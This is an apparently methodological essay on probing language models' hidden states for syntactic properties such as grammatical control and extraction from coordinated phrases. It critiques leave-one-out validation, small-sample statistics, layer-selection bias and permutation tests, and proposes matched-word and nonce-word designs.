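A probe that memorised the label of every verb in its training data and answered "object control" for all others would get at most 20 of the 24 subject-control items right in item-out validation, because four English verbs occur only once. In word-out validation it would get none right, or about half if it guessed at random for unfamiliar verbs. A probe that only memorises can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending on how it handles new verbs. The 0.500 for Qwen3-0.6B Base could mean either that the probe learned nothing general or that it overcame the misleading cues half the time.

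The item-out scores suggest that the smaller models' probes learned slightly more than a list of words and their labels. The probes for the Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B base models each labeled 22 of 24 items correctly, two more than the imaginary memorizer could. Each probe must therefore have correctly labeled at least two of the four English verbs that occur only once, even though those verbs were absent from its training data. Two out of four could easily be luck, but the result doesn't fit the description of these probes as simple lookups.

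The stable object-control scores do not show that object control is independent of the verb in every model, either. If no verb appears in both halves of the dataset, the 24 object-control items use 23 different verbs. For 22 of those items, holding out the verb removes the same training data as holding out the item, so comparing the two could reveal little about dependence on the verb. The hypothetical memorizer would also get every object-control item right, because its answer for unknown verbs happens to be correct for these items.

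The comparison shows how noisy the scores are. The largest gap between item-out and word-out accuracy for object control was 0.111. Only two items had different training data, and they could account for at most 0.083 of that gap. The rest must come from variation between training runs. Yet Lu and colleagues treat a gap of 0.10 as the threshold for leakage.

The finding that the smaller models' probes relied heavily on familiar verbs still holds, since a drop from 22 correct answers to 6 is too large to be noise. But this finding is about what the probes learned from a few dozen examples, and the hidden states may contain more general information that probes trained on balanced data would find. A fairer version would remove equal numbers of object-control and subject-control items from the same language in each fold. For "versprach", that would mean removing all the German sentences from training.

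### Unseen verbs with familiar meanings

The result for Qwen3-14B is more convincing because the misleading cues make success harder. Over three training runs, its probe gave 70 correct answers out of 72 on subject-control sentences with unseen verbs. Both scores stayed above 0.9 from layer 12 to layer 25, so the result doesn't depend on a single layer. The probe had learned something that applies to more than one verb.

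The probe may have recognized the verb's meaning rather than the control relation. When the German "versprach" is held out, "promised" stays in the training data, and so does the Chinese verb "daying", which also means "promise". If the model represents translations similarly, a probe that has learned to recognize promising will label "versprach" correctly without any information about who leaves. Larger models may align the three languages better, which would explain the contrast with the smaller ones equally well.

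A stricter test would hold out every verb meaning "promise" in all three languages at once. Even that might not be enough, because the few English verbs that work like "promise" mostly express a commitment, such as "vow" and "pledge". A model may use this shared meaning to work out who leaves, but a direction can encode commitment without encoding who leaves.

Such similarity can be enough for a probe to succeed on held-out words. The network that Kann and colleagues trained on static GloVe vectors in effect passed a word-out test, although its input contained no sentences. Word-out validation can therefore rule out memorized words as the explanation, but not distributional confounds.

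The labels in this dataset make it especially hard to tell verb type from control. The answer is always the subject for one group of verbs and always the object for the other, so a probe that detects the group can answer correctly without connecting either noun with leaving. Qwen3-14B's score is good evidence that its states separate the two groups of verbs, including verbs new to the probe, but much weaker evidence for Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the probe "reads the control relation itself".

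The position of the hidden states also matters here, and the paper describes it unclearly. Probes on the "v" position alone scored 1.000 with item-out and 0.889 with word-out validation for subject control in Qwen3-14B. The main text defines "v" as the lower predicate, which is "leave" in "John promised Mary to leave". The appendix calls it the "verb token" and says it exposes the probe to the verb the most, which sounds like "promised". At "promised", the model has processed only "John promised", so the probe could succeed only by recognizing the kind of verb. At "leave", the model has processed both nouns and could have worked out who is leaving, though the hidden state could also just carry information forward from "promised". "Leave" is the more likely reading, because the paper's listed annotations for each item include the lower predicate but not the main verb.

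The word-out comparison also leaves out the mid-sized model, Qwen3-1.7B. Lu and colleagues did train probes on it, and the base version's best item-out score over both types of control was 0.986. Because the word-out comparison includes only one large model, it is too early to say at what size the probes begin to generalize, or whether size is responsible.

### The two "woke up" phrases

In the 16 phrases that Boguraev and Mahowald used, "woke up and smelled" and "woke up and thought of" both belong to the acceptable group. They tested their GloVe classifier with item-out validation, so it was trained on one of these phrases whenever it was tested on the other. Its input was only the first verb or the first verb phrase, which is identical in the two items, so the training data already contained the test input with the correct label.

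For the first verb alone, holding out whole words would change the training data only for the two "woke" phrases, so the score of 12 out of 16 could become anything from 10 to 14. For the whole first verb phrase, it would also change the training data for "came back" and "sat back", which share a word, so the perfect score could fall to 12 at worst. Memorized words therefore can't explain most of either result.

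The repetition matters more for the directions learned from the language models. If one "woke up" phrase was in training and the other was among the two held-out acceptable phrases, the second wasn't really new. Sentences with either phrase are identical up to and including "and", as in "I know what she woke up and", so gpt2's hidden states are identical up to that point too. Holding out two of the eight acceptable phrases at random would separate the pair in 12 of the 28 possible choices. Keeping both phrases on the same side of the split would prevent this.

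Words also repeat after "and". "Got" occurs in two acceptable phrases and "enrolled in" in two unacceptable ones, while "read" is the second verb of one unacceptable phrase and the first verb of another. For directions learned at the end of the phrase, a test that holds out whole words would also have to keep phrases that share any of these words together.

Transitivity could explain even a perfect word-out score. If both "woke up" phrases are held out, the training data still contain "came back", "ran out" and "sat back", which also have a short adverb after the verb and no object. If those are held out too, "went home" and "drove to the market" remain, and they have no object either. Because one group always has an object and the other never does, no split of these 16 phrases into training and test sets can separate extraction from transitivity.

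## How much a leave-one-out score on a few items can show

Boguraev and Mahowald's GloVe classifier labelled 12 of their 16 phrases correctly from the first verb and all 16 from the first verb phrase. Sixteen phrases are enough for only a rough answer, even to the narrow question of whether the words predict the two groups.

### Why training accuracy is worthless here

If a researcher tested the classifier on the same phrases it had learned from, a perfect score would mean nothing. A linear probe on vectors with 15 entries has 15 weights and a constant, so it has 16 adjustable numbers. Suppose it should give +1 to every acceptable phrase and −1 to every unacceptable one. Each phrase, with vector x and label y, then supplies one equation:

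w·x + c = y.

That makes 16 equations in 16 unknowns. They have a solution for any labels unless one vector is an exact weighted average of some of the others (negative weights included). Points are in general position when none of them is such an average.

A linear probe can divide the same points in fewer ways when it has fewer dimensions to work with. There are 65,536 ways to divide 16 points into two labelled groups. A straight line in two dimensions can produce only 242 of them. A linear probe can produce exactly half in seven dimensions and all of them in 15 or more. GloVe vectors have 50 to 300 entries and gpt2's hidden states have 768, so a probe on either could fit any two-group labelling of the 16 phrases, even one unrelated to their linguistic properties.

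The one small exception in this sample is that "woke up" occurs twice, so the first verb phrases have only 15 distinct vectors, and no probe can give the two copies different labels. A probe can still fit every labelling that gives both copies the same label, including the real one.

### What 12 and 16 correct answers are worth

Item-out validation avoids this problem by testing each phrase on a classifier that hasn't seen it. A classifier that guessed at random would get 12 or more of the 16 right with probability

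(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 0.038,

where the five numbers count the ways to get exactly 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 right. The table gives the same calculation for other scores, with the exact 95% interval for the classifier's true accuracy on new phrases of the same kind.

| Correct out of 16 | One-sided p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (69%) | 0.105 | 0.41 to 0.89 |
| 12 (75%) | 0.038 | 0.48 to 0.93 |
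| 13 (81%) | 0.011 | 0.54 to 0.96 |
| 14 (88%) | 0.002 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 15 (94%) | 0.0003 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| 16 (100%) | 0.00002 | 0.79 to 1.00 |

The interval for 12 correct answers includes 0.5 even though the p-value is below 0.05, because the interval is two-sided and the p-value is one-sided. With one fewer correct answer, the result would not have been significant by either standard.

For a perfect score, the lower end of the interval is the accuracy p at which p¹⁶ = 0.025, or about 0.79. A classifier that mislabels one new phrase in five would still get all 16 right about 3% of the time. A lower end above 0.9 would require a perfect score on at least 36 phrases.

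The difference between the two scores is also weak evidence that the words after the first verb add something, because it rests on four phrases. McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same items, uses only the items that exactly one of them gets right. Here there are four, and the classifier with the whole verb phrase gets all four right. If neither classifier were better, each of those phrases would be equally likely to favour either one, so a split this lopsided in either direction would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The better reason to believe in the difference is that the extra words show whether the verb has an object.

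All these figures assume that the 16 tests are independent coin flips, which they aren't. Any two of the 16 training sets share 14 of their 15 phrases, so one odd phrase can push many classifiers the same way. Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, measured the effect of such overlap on classifiers used to identify what a person was looking at from brain scans. They simulated scans that contained only noise, so a valid test at the 5% level should have found an effect in 5% of experiments. With 15 rounds of validation, a binomial test found no effect in any of 1,000 experiments. When they tested each part of the data ten times, with a different partner each time, and counted 150 rounds, it found an effect in 16%. Binomial figures can therefore err in either direction, so the table is only a guide.

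### A guesser that is always wrong

Leave-one-out validation also introduces a bias, usually against the classifier. Suppose a classifier ignores the phrases and always answers with the more common label in its training data. With eight acceptable and eight unacceptable phrases, it should be right half the time, but it scores 0 out of 16. Holding out an acceptable phrase leaves seven acceptable phrases and eight unacceptable ones, so the classifier answers "unacceptable". Holding out an unacceptable phrase makes it answer "acceptable". *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* describes the same result with 50 examples in each class.

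Practical classifiers have a milder form of the problem. When the input barely predicts the label, a logistic regression outputs probabilities close to the class proportions in its training data. For the 16 phrases, it would give each held-out acceptable phrase a probability of about 7/15 (0.47) of being acceptable and each held-out unacceptable phrase about 8/15 (0.53), so it would misclassify all 16.

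Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured this effect on random features with random labels. Their score was the auROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so chance is 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23. These datasets had at least 250 examples, so removing one changed the class proportions by less than half a percentage point. But the auROC depends only on the ranking, and a tiny shift is enough to reverse a ranking if it is always in the wrong direction. Random forests and a method that copies the labels of the five nearest examples rely less on the class proportions, and both averaged 0.48.

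Their remedy, rebalanced leave-one-out, works like this for the 16 phrases:

1. Hold out one phrase.
2. Remove a randomly chosen phrase of the opposite group from the training data, which leaves seven of each.
3. Train the classifier on those 14 phrases and test it on the held-out one.
4. Repeat until every phrase has been the held-out one, then compute the score.

With rebalancing, logistic regression on random data scored about 0.5, as it should, but each round had one fewer training phrase. To avoid depending on which phrase the random draw removes, a researcher can train on each of the eight possible sets and average the predictions, though the sample size is still 16 phrases, not 128. Holding out one phrase from each group at a time also keeps the training data balanced.

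In a 2024 preprint, Austin and colleagues advise against leaving the training data unchanged and correcting the predictions afterwards by standardizing them against the classifier's predictions on its training data. On random data, this correction gave a classifier that copies its nearest neighbour's label an auROC above 0.5 in every setting, and above 0.8 when one class was much larger than the other, because it made the class proportions a clue to the held-out item's label.

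On 49 benchmark datasets, rebalancing raised the median auROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81, with the largest gains on hard tasks. The GloVe score of 12 out of 16 may therefore be too low, especially if some of the four errors were near the boundary. A bias against the classifier can't have lowered the score of 16 out of 16, and it is no reason to think that score is too high.

The bias would also affect the suggestion to predict human ratings for all 33 phrases instead of two groups. Holding out a highly rated phrase lowers the average rating in the training data, which lowers the prediction. For numerical labels, the preprint's remedy is to also remove the one training item whose absence brings the training average closest to the full-data average without passing it. In the researchers' simulations, this reduced but did not eliminate the bias.

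### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test doesn't assume that the rounds are coin flips. It measures how well the same procedure does when the labels are meaningless. Golland and Fischl adopted it for comparing medical scans, where, as with hidden states, there are many dimensions and few training examples. Applied to the 16 phrases, the test has five steps:

1. Run the item-out validation with the real labels and record the score.
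2. Shuffle the labels, so that a random eight phrases count as acceptable and the rest as unacceptable.
3. Run the whole validation again with the shuffled labels, training all 16 classifiers from scratch, and record the score.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 m times, and let b be the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.
5. Compute p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

Many programs compute b/m instead, which gives zero if no shuffle matches the real score. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that the real labelling is itself one of the possible labellings, so the chance of a score this high is never zero. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest p-value the correct formula can give is 1/1,001. The error matters more when a researcher runs many tests. In their example, a study tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and none of the genes has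 a real effect. About 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them, because zero multiplied by 30,000 is still zero. Interpretability studies that test every layer and word position run far fewer tests, but they can make the same mistake.

With 16 phrases, a computer can try every labelling, so random shuffles are unnecessary. There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight phrases count as acceptable. Swapping the names of the two groups doesn't change the score, so the full test needs only 6,435 runs of 16 small regressions each, which take a few minutes. The real labelling always ties with its swapped version, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/12,870, or about 0.00016. The actual p-value could be larger, because other labellings might also score 16 out of 16.

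The shuffled runs have the same imbalance of seven against eight as the real one, so the test also accounts for the bias against the classifier. But the test is unreliable if the shuffling breaks up items that belong together. Schreiber and Krekelberg found this with brain scans, where the signal changes so slowly that neighbouring measurements are similar. Shuffling the labels of single measurements produced too many false positives. Shuffling whole blocks of neighbouring measurements brought the rate back to 5%.

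Sentences built from the same phrase resemble each other, so a researcher should shuffle labels by phrase, not by sentence. The two "woke up" phrases should also always get the same label. With the real labels, each helps the classifier label the other. In 6,864 of the 12,870 labellings they have opposite labels, so each pushes the classifier toward the wrong label for the other, which makes the real score look more exceptional than it is. Giving them the same label leaves 6,006 labellings and a smallest possible p-value of about 0.0003.

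*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes a label-shuffling test as assessing whether a classifier has found "a real class structure in the data". A small p-value shows that the words predict the groups, but not why. Renaming the two groups "has no object" and "has an object" would leave every score, and therefore the p-value, unchanged.

### A hundred sentences from four phrases

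Boguraev and Mahowald tested the directions they learned with DAS on even fewer items. In each run, they used 100 sentence pairs, but those pairs contained only the four held-out phrases, which can form only four different pairings.

A classifier that makes one random guess for each unfamiliar phrase and repeats it in every sentence will get all four phrases right one time in 16. If each phrase appears in 25 sentences, the classifier then scores 100 out of 100. A binomial test on the sentences would put the probability of that score at 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, when it is 1 in 16. Treating the sentences as independent in this way is called pseudo-replication.

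How much the extra sentences are worth depends on how similar the results are within a phrase. For n sentences, with m sentences per phrase and a correlation of ρ between results for the same phrase, the number of independent observations they are worth is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 100 sentences, 25 per phrase, and a correlation of 1, the effective sample size is 100/25 = 4. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 100/13, or about 8. For the GloVe classifier the correlation is exactly 1, because its input doesn't change with the subject or the opening words. The hidden states in gpt2 do change somewhat, so more sentences give a better estimate of how each of the four phrases behaves, but they provide no information about a fifth phrase.

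Repeating the procedure five times with new random splits helps, but less than five independent tests would. Each phrase has a one-in-four chance of being held out in a given run, so it has a 24% chance of never being held out in five runs ((3/4)⁵). On average, nearly four of the 16 phrases would never be tested. Dividing the phrases into four fixed folds would test each phrase once, in four runs instead of five.

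Lu and colleagues handle this problem well in one place and badly in another. Their 48 sentences on grammatical control come in 16 groups of translations, and a sentence and its translations are far from independent. To estimate uncertainty in their accuracy figures, they therefore resampled whole groups with replacement 10,000 times. The resulting 95% intervals were 0.23 to 0.42 wide, which realistically reflects how little 48 sentences can show. The method would fail for a perfect score, because every resample would also be perfect and the interval would have no width. But they also write that their claims rest on more than the 48 items, and one reason they give is that they swapped hidden states in over 10,000 combinations of model, layer and item, even though extra layers and models add no new verbs.

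In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized experiments on human readers for much the same reason. Researchers checked whether their results would hold for new participants but not whether they would hold for new words. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. If the claim is about verbs in general, the verbs in the experiment are a sample, and another sample might give another result. Forster and Dickinson ran simulations of the problem in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only between participants, or only between items, gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

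*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would be wary of a brain study that compared five highly variable people with five others, yet many compare similarly small and variable sets of stimuli. A study of gpt2 depends even more on its stimuli, because it has only one participant. Running DAS five times does not add participants, because every run uses the same trained model.

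Psychologists now often use mixed-effects models, which estimate how much results vary between items as well as between people. According to *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, their main advantage is in studies meant to generalize to new stimuli. Such a model can't make up for testing only four phrases, though, because two phrases per group give almost no information about how much phrases vary.

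Clark's worry about variation between words applies here because the two groups of phrases match only in length. One objection to Clark is that experimenters rarely pick their words at random and that careful matching between conditions removes much of this variation, which is a fair defence of a well-matched experiment but not of this one. The phrases also come from the two ends of the rating scale, so even the exact intervals apply only to phrases chosen that way. We can infer little from them about "took an axe and whacked" or the doubtful phrases in the middle.

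### Picking the best layer

Researchers rarely train just one probe, and picking the best of many scores tends to overstate how well the probes work. gpt2 has 12 layers, and the coordinated phrases have four positions to probe (the first verb, the words after it, "and", and the second verb). If the hidden states contained nothing useful and each probe guessed independently, each would have a 3.8% chance of getting at least 12 of 16 phrases right. The chance that at least one of 12 layers did so would be 38%, and with all 48 combinations of layer and position it would be 85%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real figures for 12 and 48 probes would be lower.

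This kind of selection affects Lu and colleagues' main result. They compare three measures of whether a model can identify who leaves in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave". The first is the accuracy of the model's answers, averaged over two question formats. The second applies the model's own output layer to earlier hidden states and takes the score from the best layer. The third is the score of the best linear probe across all layers and five combinations of word positions. They report that in all seven models, the first measure is no higher than the second, and the second is no higher than the third. They conclude that models encode more than they use.

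Pure guessing would tend to produce the same order. For a model with 40 layers, the first measure involves no selection, the second is the best of about 40 scores, and the third is the best of about 200. With 48 items and independent guesses, the expected values would be 0.50, about 0.66 and about 0.70. Gemma-4 E4B scored 0.562, 0.604 and 0.604, and Llama-3.2-1B Instruct scored 0.510, 0.583 and 0.625. These scores can be explained without a gap between what the models encode and what they use. However, selection among guessers could not plausibly produce Qwen3-14B's perfect probe score of 48 out of 48.

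Lu and colleagues acknowledge the "selection optimism" in their probe scores and say that word-out validation bounds it. It can't do that fully, because they compute the word-out score on the same 48 sentences they used to select the layer. If that layer scored well on those sentences partly by chance, its word-out score can be inflated too.

The usual remedy is nested validation, which keeps the test phrases out of the choice of layer. For the 16 phrases, a researcher could proceed as follows:

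1. Set aside one phrase from each group.
2. Using only the other 14, run a complete validation at every layer and position, and choose the combination with the best score.
3. Train a probe there on all 14 phrases, and test it once on the two set aside.
4. Repeat with new pairs until every phrase has served as a test, and report the accuracy on those tests.

The final score applies to the whole procedure, including the search, which may select different layers in different rounds. If the selected layers vary widely, the data probably can't support a claim about where in the model the property is encoded. A permutation test can also account for the search if the researcher repeats it for every shuffled labelling.

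Nesting doesn't correct the imbalance between folds. Austin and colleagues found in their preprint that nested leave-one-out still scored worse than chance on random data, and that rebalancing the outer rounds fixed this. The imbalance also distorts the choice of regularization strength. Regularization is a penalty on large weights that many classifiers use to avoid fitting every quirk of the training data. A strong penalty keeps predictions close to the class proportions, where the bias does the most harm. On random data, the most strongly regularized models had an auROC of 0 and the least regularized about 0.48. In a medical dataset on side effects of cancer treatment, ordinary leave-one-out favoured a much weaker penalty than rebalanced leave-one-out did. Weakening the penalty is the wrong change for probes that can already fit any labelling of the phrases.

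With so few phrases, the inner search in step 2 is very noisy, so it is better to fix the layer in advance where possible. Boguraev and Mahowald could have done this because they had already learned directions from ordinary embedded questions such as "I saw what she got", which contain no coordination. Choosing the layer where those directions worked best would have left all 16 phrases for testing.

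## Designs that keep the words the same

The 16 phrases that Boguraev and Mahowald used can't separate extraction from transitivity, so a researcher needs different ones. In a matched-lexicon design, both classes use the same words and differ only in structure, meaning or context. For example, "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" have the same average static vector, so a classifier trained on such averages has to give both the same label and will get exactly one right.

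Few experiments match the words this completely. Some hold constant only the word most likely to explain the result, usually a verb. Others hold a whole sentence constant and change what comes before it. Nonce-word designs instead keep the structure and replace the words with meaningless ones.

### The same verb with a different clause

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested whether language models represent clause boundaries that ordinary dependency trees leave out. They built 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

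- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three questions, one link in the dependency tree connects the inner subject ("him" or "he") to its verb ("eat" or "ate"). Chen and Chin trained structural probes on ordinary English web text and measured the probe's distance between these two words in 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A probe that recovered only tree distance would give the same value for all three.

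The distance was shorter in "think he ate" and longer in "expect him to eat" than in "see him eat", at most layers of every model. The median differences were about 0.1 to 0.3, on a baseline of 2 to 3. Chen and Chin explain this with phase theory, in which grammar builds sentences in chunks called phases. On their account, the subject and verb of a finite clause (one with a tensed verb, like "he ate") are in the same chunk, while in an infinitive a boundary separates them.

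But the main verbs, "think" and "expect", also differ in meaning. Chen and Chin ran a control with "expect" in both questions, comparing "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?" The distance was still longer for the infinitive in all 13 models, by a median of 0.19 to 0.39, so a difference in main verbs can't explain this contrast.

The verb-matched result rests on one verb, "expect", because almost no other verb would work. "Believe" also allows both finite and infinitive clauses, but its infinitive has to be "believe him to have eaten", which adds a difference in timing. Even with "expect", few people would ask "What did she expect he ate?"

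The control also leaves a difference in length. "To" comes between "him" and "eat", but nothing comes between "he" and "ate", so a probe that responded to the number of intervening words would produce the same contrast. Chen and Chin's main argument against this explanation is that "he ate" had a shorter distance than "him eat", although the two words are adjacent in both. But that comparison uses "think" with "he ate" and "see" with "him eat", so the verb could explain the difference. When they replaced "think" with "expect", the median difference from "see him eat" was no longer negative in four of the 13 models. No single comparison rules out both the verb and the length as explanations.

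The researchers controlled for length by changing the model's hidden states instead of the sentence. They ran a question such as "What did she expect him to eat?", replaced the hidden state at "expect" with the state at a verb like "think" from a matched question, and measured the distance between "him" and "eat" again. The number of words between the two stayed the same. If clause structure matters, the distance should shrink after this swap and grow after the reverse one. It did both in 10 of the 13 models.

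Phase theory also predicts that the distance between "what" and the inner subject will change in the opposite direction each time. All four changes went in the predicted direction in eight models. If the direction of each change were random, this would happen in about one model in 16. Replacing a verb with another that takes the same kind of clause had smaller effects, in no consistent direction.

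The swap reintroduces a difference in verb meaning, since "think" replaces "expect". A sceptic would therefore have to explain the same-verb control by length and the swap by verb meaning. Clause structure explains both results more simply, but not in every model. In Qwen3-4B, swapping in the finite verb's state increased the distance by 0.35 when it should have decreased it, and Chen and Chin suggest that the original contrast in that model may reflect length or other surface features.

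### The same words in swapped roles

In ordinary text, a noun often predicts its own grammatical role. If a sentence contains "chef" and "onion", "chef" is usually the subject, so a probe could usually identify the subject just by recognizing the two words. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) tests what happens when nouns appear in the less likely role.

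Researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to distinguish subjects from objects, using 864 examples of each from ordinary text. They trained a separate probe for each layer of BERT and GPT-2, and one on each model's static word vectors. They used the static probe's answer as a noun's expected role, then divided the test nouns into those in their expected role and those in the other one.

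For nouns in their expected role, accuracy was high from the input layer onward and barely changed. For nouns in an unexpected role, probes on the early layers mostly predicted the role the word itself suggests, and only probes past the middle of the network were accurate. Most nouns in ordinary text are in their expected role, so the overall average was high at every layer and hid this difference. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the lowest layers already encode grammatical role.

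The remaining success in later layers could come from the other words in the sentence. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore swapped subjects with objects, so that the same noun appeared in both roles with the same set of words around it. In the later layers, the probes labelled both versions accurately. The researchers also trained and tested probes on scrambled sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. These probes did little better than chance on nouns in unexpected roles, so a noun's approximate position isn't enough to identify its role.

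A more precise positional cue remains, because the subject in such sentences normally comes before the verb and the object after it. This hardly confounds a claim about grammatical subjects in English, where word order mostly determines which noun is the subject. But it limits what the probe shows about GPT-2, which hasn't yet processed the verb when it reaches "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef". Its hidden state at that point can only reflect an expectation that a noun in this position will be a subject.

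Word order is a confound if the claim is that the model represents who did what. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the author is the subject, but the lawyer does the saving. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" with two variants. The passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", describes the same event with a different structure. The swap, "The author saved the lawyer", keeps the structure but reverses who saved whom. People rated the passive as more similar to the original, but in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the swapped sentence was closer.

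Overall similarity can miss information held in a small subspace, so Denning and colleagues also trained classifiers to decide whether the same person performed the action in two sentences. Even with matched nouns and verbs, a classifier given only simple actives and passives could have succeeded by detecting noun order and the word "by", because the roles match when the nouns come in opposite orders and only one sentence contains "by". The researchers prevented this shortcut by using 12 sentence structures, including "It was the milk that the man gave the woman", and tested each classifier on two structures that it had not been trained on.

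They found little evidence of the roles in the hidden states, though some of BERT's attention heads, the components that set how much each word draws on the others, did capture them across structures. So Papadimitriou and colleagues' result supports a claim about grammatical role, but not one about a general record of who acted on whom.

Automatic swapping also damages some sentences. Papadimitriou and colleagues print a random sample that includes "A hand raises her girl", where the noun moved but "her" did not, and a sentence that begins "When the inches become a few plants tall". A probe may fail on such sentences because their grammar is broken, not because their meaning is unusual. The swapped sentence "His painting perfectly combines art and Chinese calligraphy" makes good sense, so swapping doesn't guarantee that words end up in unlikely roles.

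### Nonce words

Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, took sentences from an English treebank and replaced regular nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that look like English but have no meaning. They kept endings such as "-s" and all the grammatical words, so "The chef chops the onion" might become "The spruke glinches the threlb". The syntactic tree stays the same, so a probe that recovers syntax independently of meaning should do equally well on the original and altered sentences.

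Two kinds of probe were trained on normal sentences and tested on altered ones, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For one probe, the share of tree links it got right fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. All three models still beat the baselines, and the probe on BERT scored 20.4 points higher than one on fastText vectors with position information.

The other, a structural probe, gave a less favourable result. The score was the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. The baseline was the most common tree for a sentence of that length, regardless of its words. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

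The loss of lexical cues may not explain the whole drop. Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that nonsense sentences are unlike anything in a model's training data. A model also tends to split an unfamiliar word into several pieces, which may give it a less useful hidden state. Maudslay and Cotterell say the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes, and that a fair test of the models would also train the probes on nonsense, but they had too few invented words to do this. Success on nonce words is therefore more informative than failure, because a probe that keeps its accuracy can't depend on familiar content words, while a drop in accuracy may have come from losing those words or from poor input.

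Random real words avoid strange spelling, but they can make a sentence ungrammatical, as when "slept" replaces "chopped" before "the onion". *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by choosing replacements that occur elsewhere in the treebank in the same syntactic context, so that a verb with an object is replaced by another verb that can take one. In a small check, annotators judged 78% of the resulting English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% of those from an older method that didn't use the syntactic context.

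Syntactic probes were less accurate on these sentences than on the originals but kept most of their performance. The loss was larger for a left-to-right model than for one that used context on both sides. Some of the loss may come from the roughly one in five sentences that the annotators rejected. The sentences also remained unusual, since both models predicted the great majority of them less well than the originals.

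Replacing content words seems to lower scores more on tasks that depend on the meaning of a construction. *CxMP* (2026) did this in a test of four sentence patterns, including the one in "Liz gave the boy a gift". The scores of Llama 3.1 70B fell markedly, to only slightly above chance.

Implausible meaning alone doesn't always lower a probe's accuracy much. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for a direction separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models, using the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. They learned directions from plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones made of real words. Accuracy fell by only 1.06 percentage points on average, and by at most 4.34 in any model. However, accuracy had limited room to fall, because even in five of the strongest models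 the successful probes averaged only about 67%. They leave the test with nonce words to future work.

Nonce words would be a poor test for the coordinated phrases. "I know what she glinched down and threlbed" still has no object after the first verb, and "I know what she glinched sprukes and threlbed" still has one. The substitution would rule out the identity of the verbs and nouns as an explanation, but not transitivity. It would also make it nearly impossible to tell whether the two verbs describe one event, and a test should separate that feature from the presence of an object.

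### The same sentence in a different context

In their fourth experiment, Fergus and colleagues paired identical questions with different context sentences. In half the contexts, they used capitals to emphasize the part that the question was about. Each participant saw contexts with and without capitals, but never both versions of the same context.

Emphasis made the questions sound better (coefficient 0.53, z = 3.48, p < 0.001). The coefficient is on the statistical model's scale, not in rating points. If the model used the usual logit scale, the odds of a rating above any given level were about 1.7 times as high with emphasis. Both versions of the question used the same words, so the words can't explain the difference.

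The same design could test a learned direction. What follows is a proposal, and the examples are invented:

1. Choose one embedded question, such as "I know what she went home and got".
2. Write a context that makes the two verbs parts of one errand ("She needed something from her house") and another that separates them ("She did two unrelated things that day").
3. Run the model on each context followed by the question, and record where the hidden state at "and" falls along the direction.
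4. Subtract the second position from the first.

The difference should be zero if the direction encodes only whether the question contains an object, or only the word before "and". If it instead tracks how easily people can extract from the phrase, the first context should move the state toward the extractable end.

The single-event context and the emphasis each raised people's ratings by roughly an eighth of the gap between the two groups of phrases. If a phrase's position along the direction varied linearly with these ratings, each manipulation would shift it by a similarly small fraction of the gap between the groups.

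Even when the question's own words can't cause a shift, the words of the context can, because hidden states carry information forward. For example, "unrelated" in the context might affect every later "and", whatever it joins. The researcher could check this by putting the same contexts before a plain list, such as "I know she likes tea and coffee", and subtracting any shift at that "and" as well. Using several differently worded contexts of each type would also help.

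Capitals would be a poor way to create emphasis for a model, because they change how it splits the word into tokens and so how easily it can match the phrase when it appears again in the question. Word order would be safer.

Before looking at the direction, the researcher should check whether the context changes the model's predictions. If the wh-licensing score stays the same, the context probably hasn't affected how the model treats the question, so there is no reason to expect an effect along the direction.

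### A two-by-two set for coordination

Context can show that a direction responds to more than the words of the question, but it can't show how much the direction also responds to the object. Measuring both requires phrases in which the object and the number of events vary independently. The phrases below are invented, and nobody has collected ratings for them. Each completes a sentence that begins "I know what she".

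| | One event | Two events |
|---|---|---|
| **No object after the first verb** | A: sat down and wrote; went out and bought; leaned over and cut | B: fell down and wrote; dined out and bought; slept over and cut |
| **Object after the first verb** | C: grabbed paper and wrote; took cash and bought; took scissors and cut | D: sold paper and wrote; lost cash and bought; sold scissors and cut |

Each of the second verbs appears once in every cell, so these verbs can't explain a difference between cells. Within a row, the word before "and" stays the same. All the phrases have four words, but the number of tokens may vary because a model might split "scissors" into more than one.

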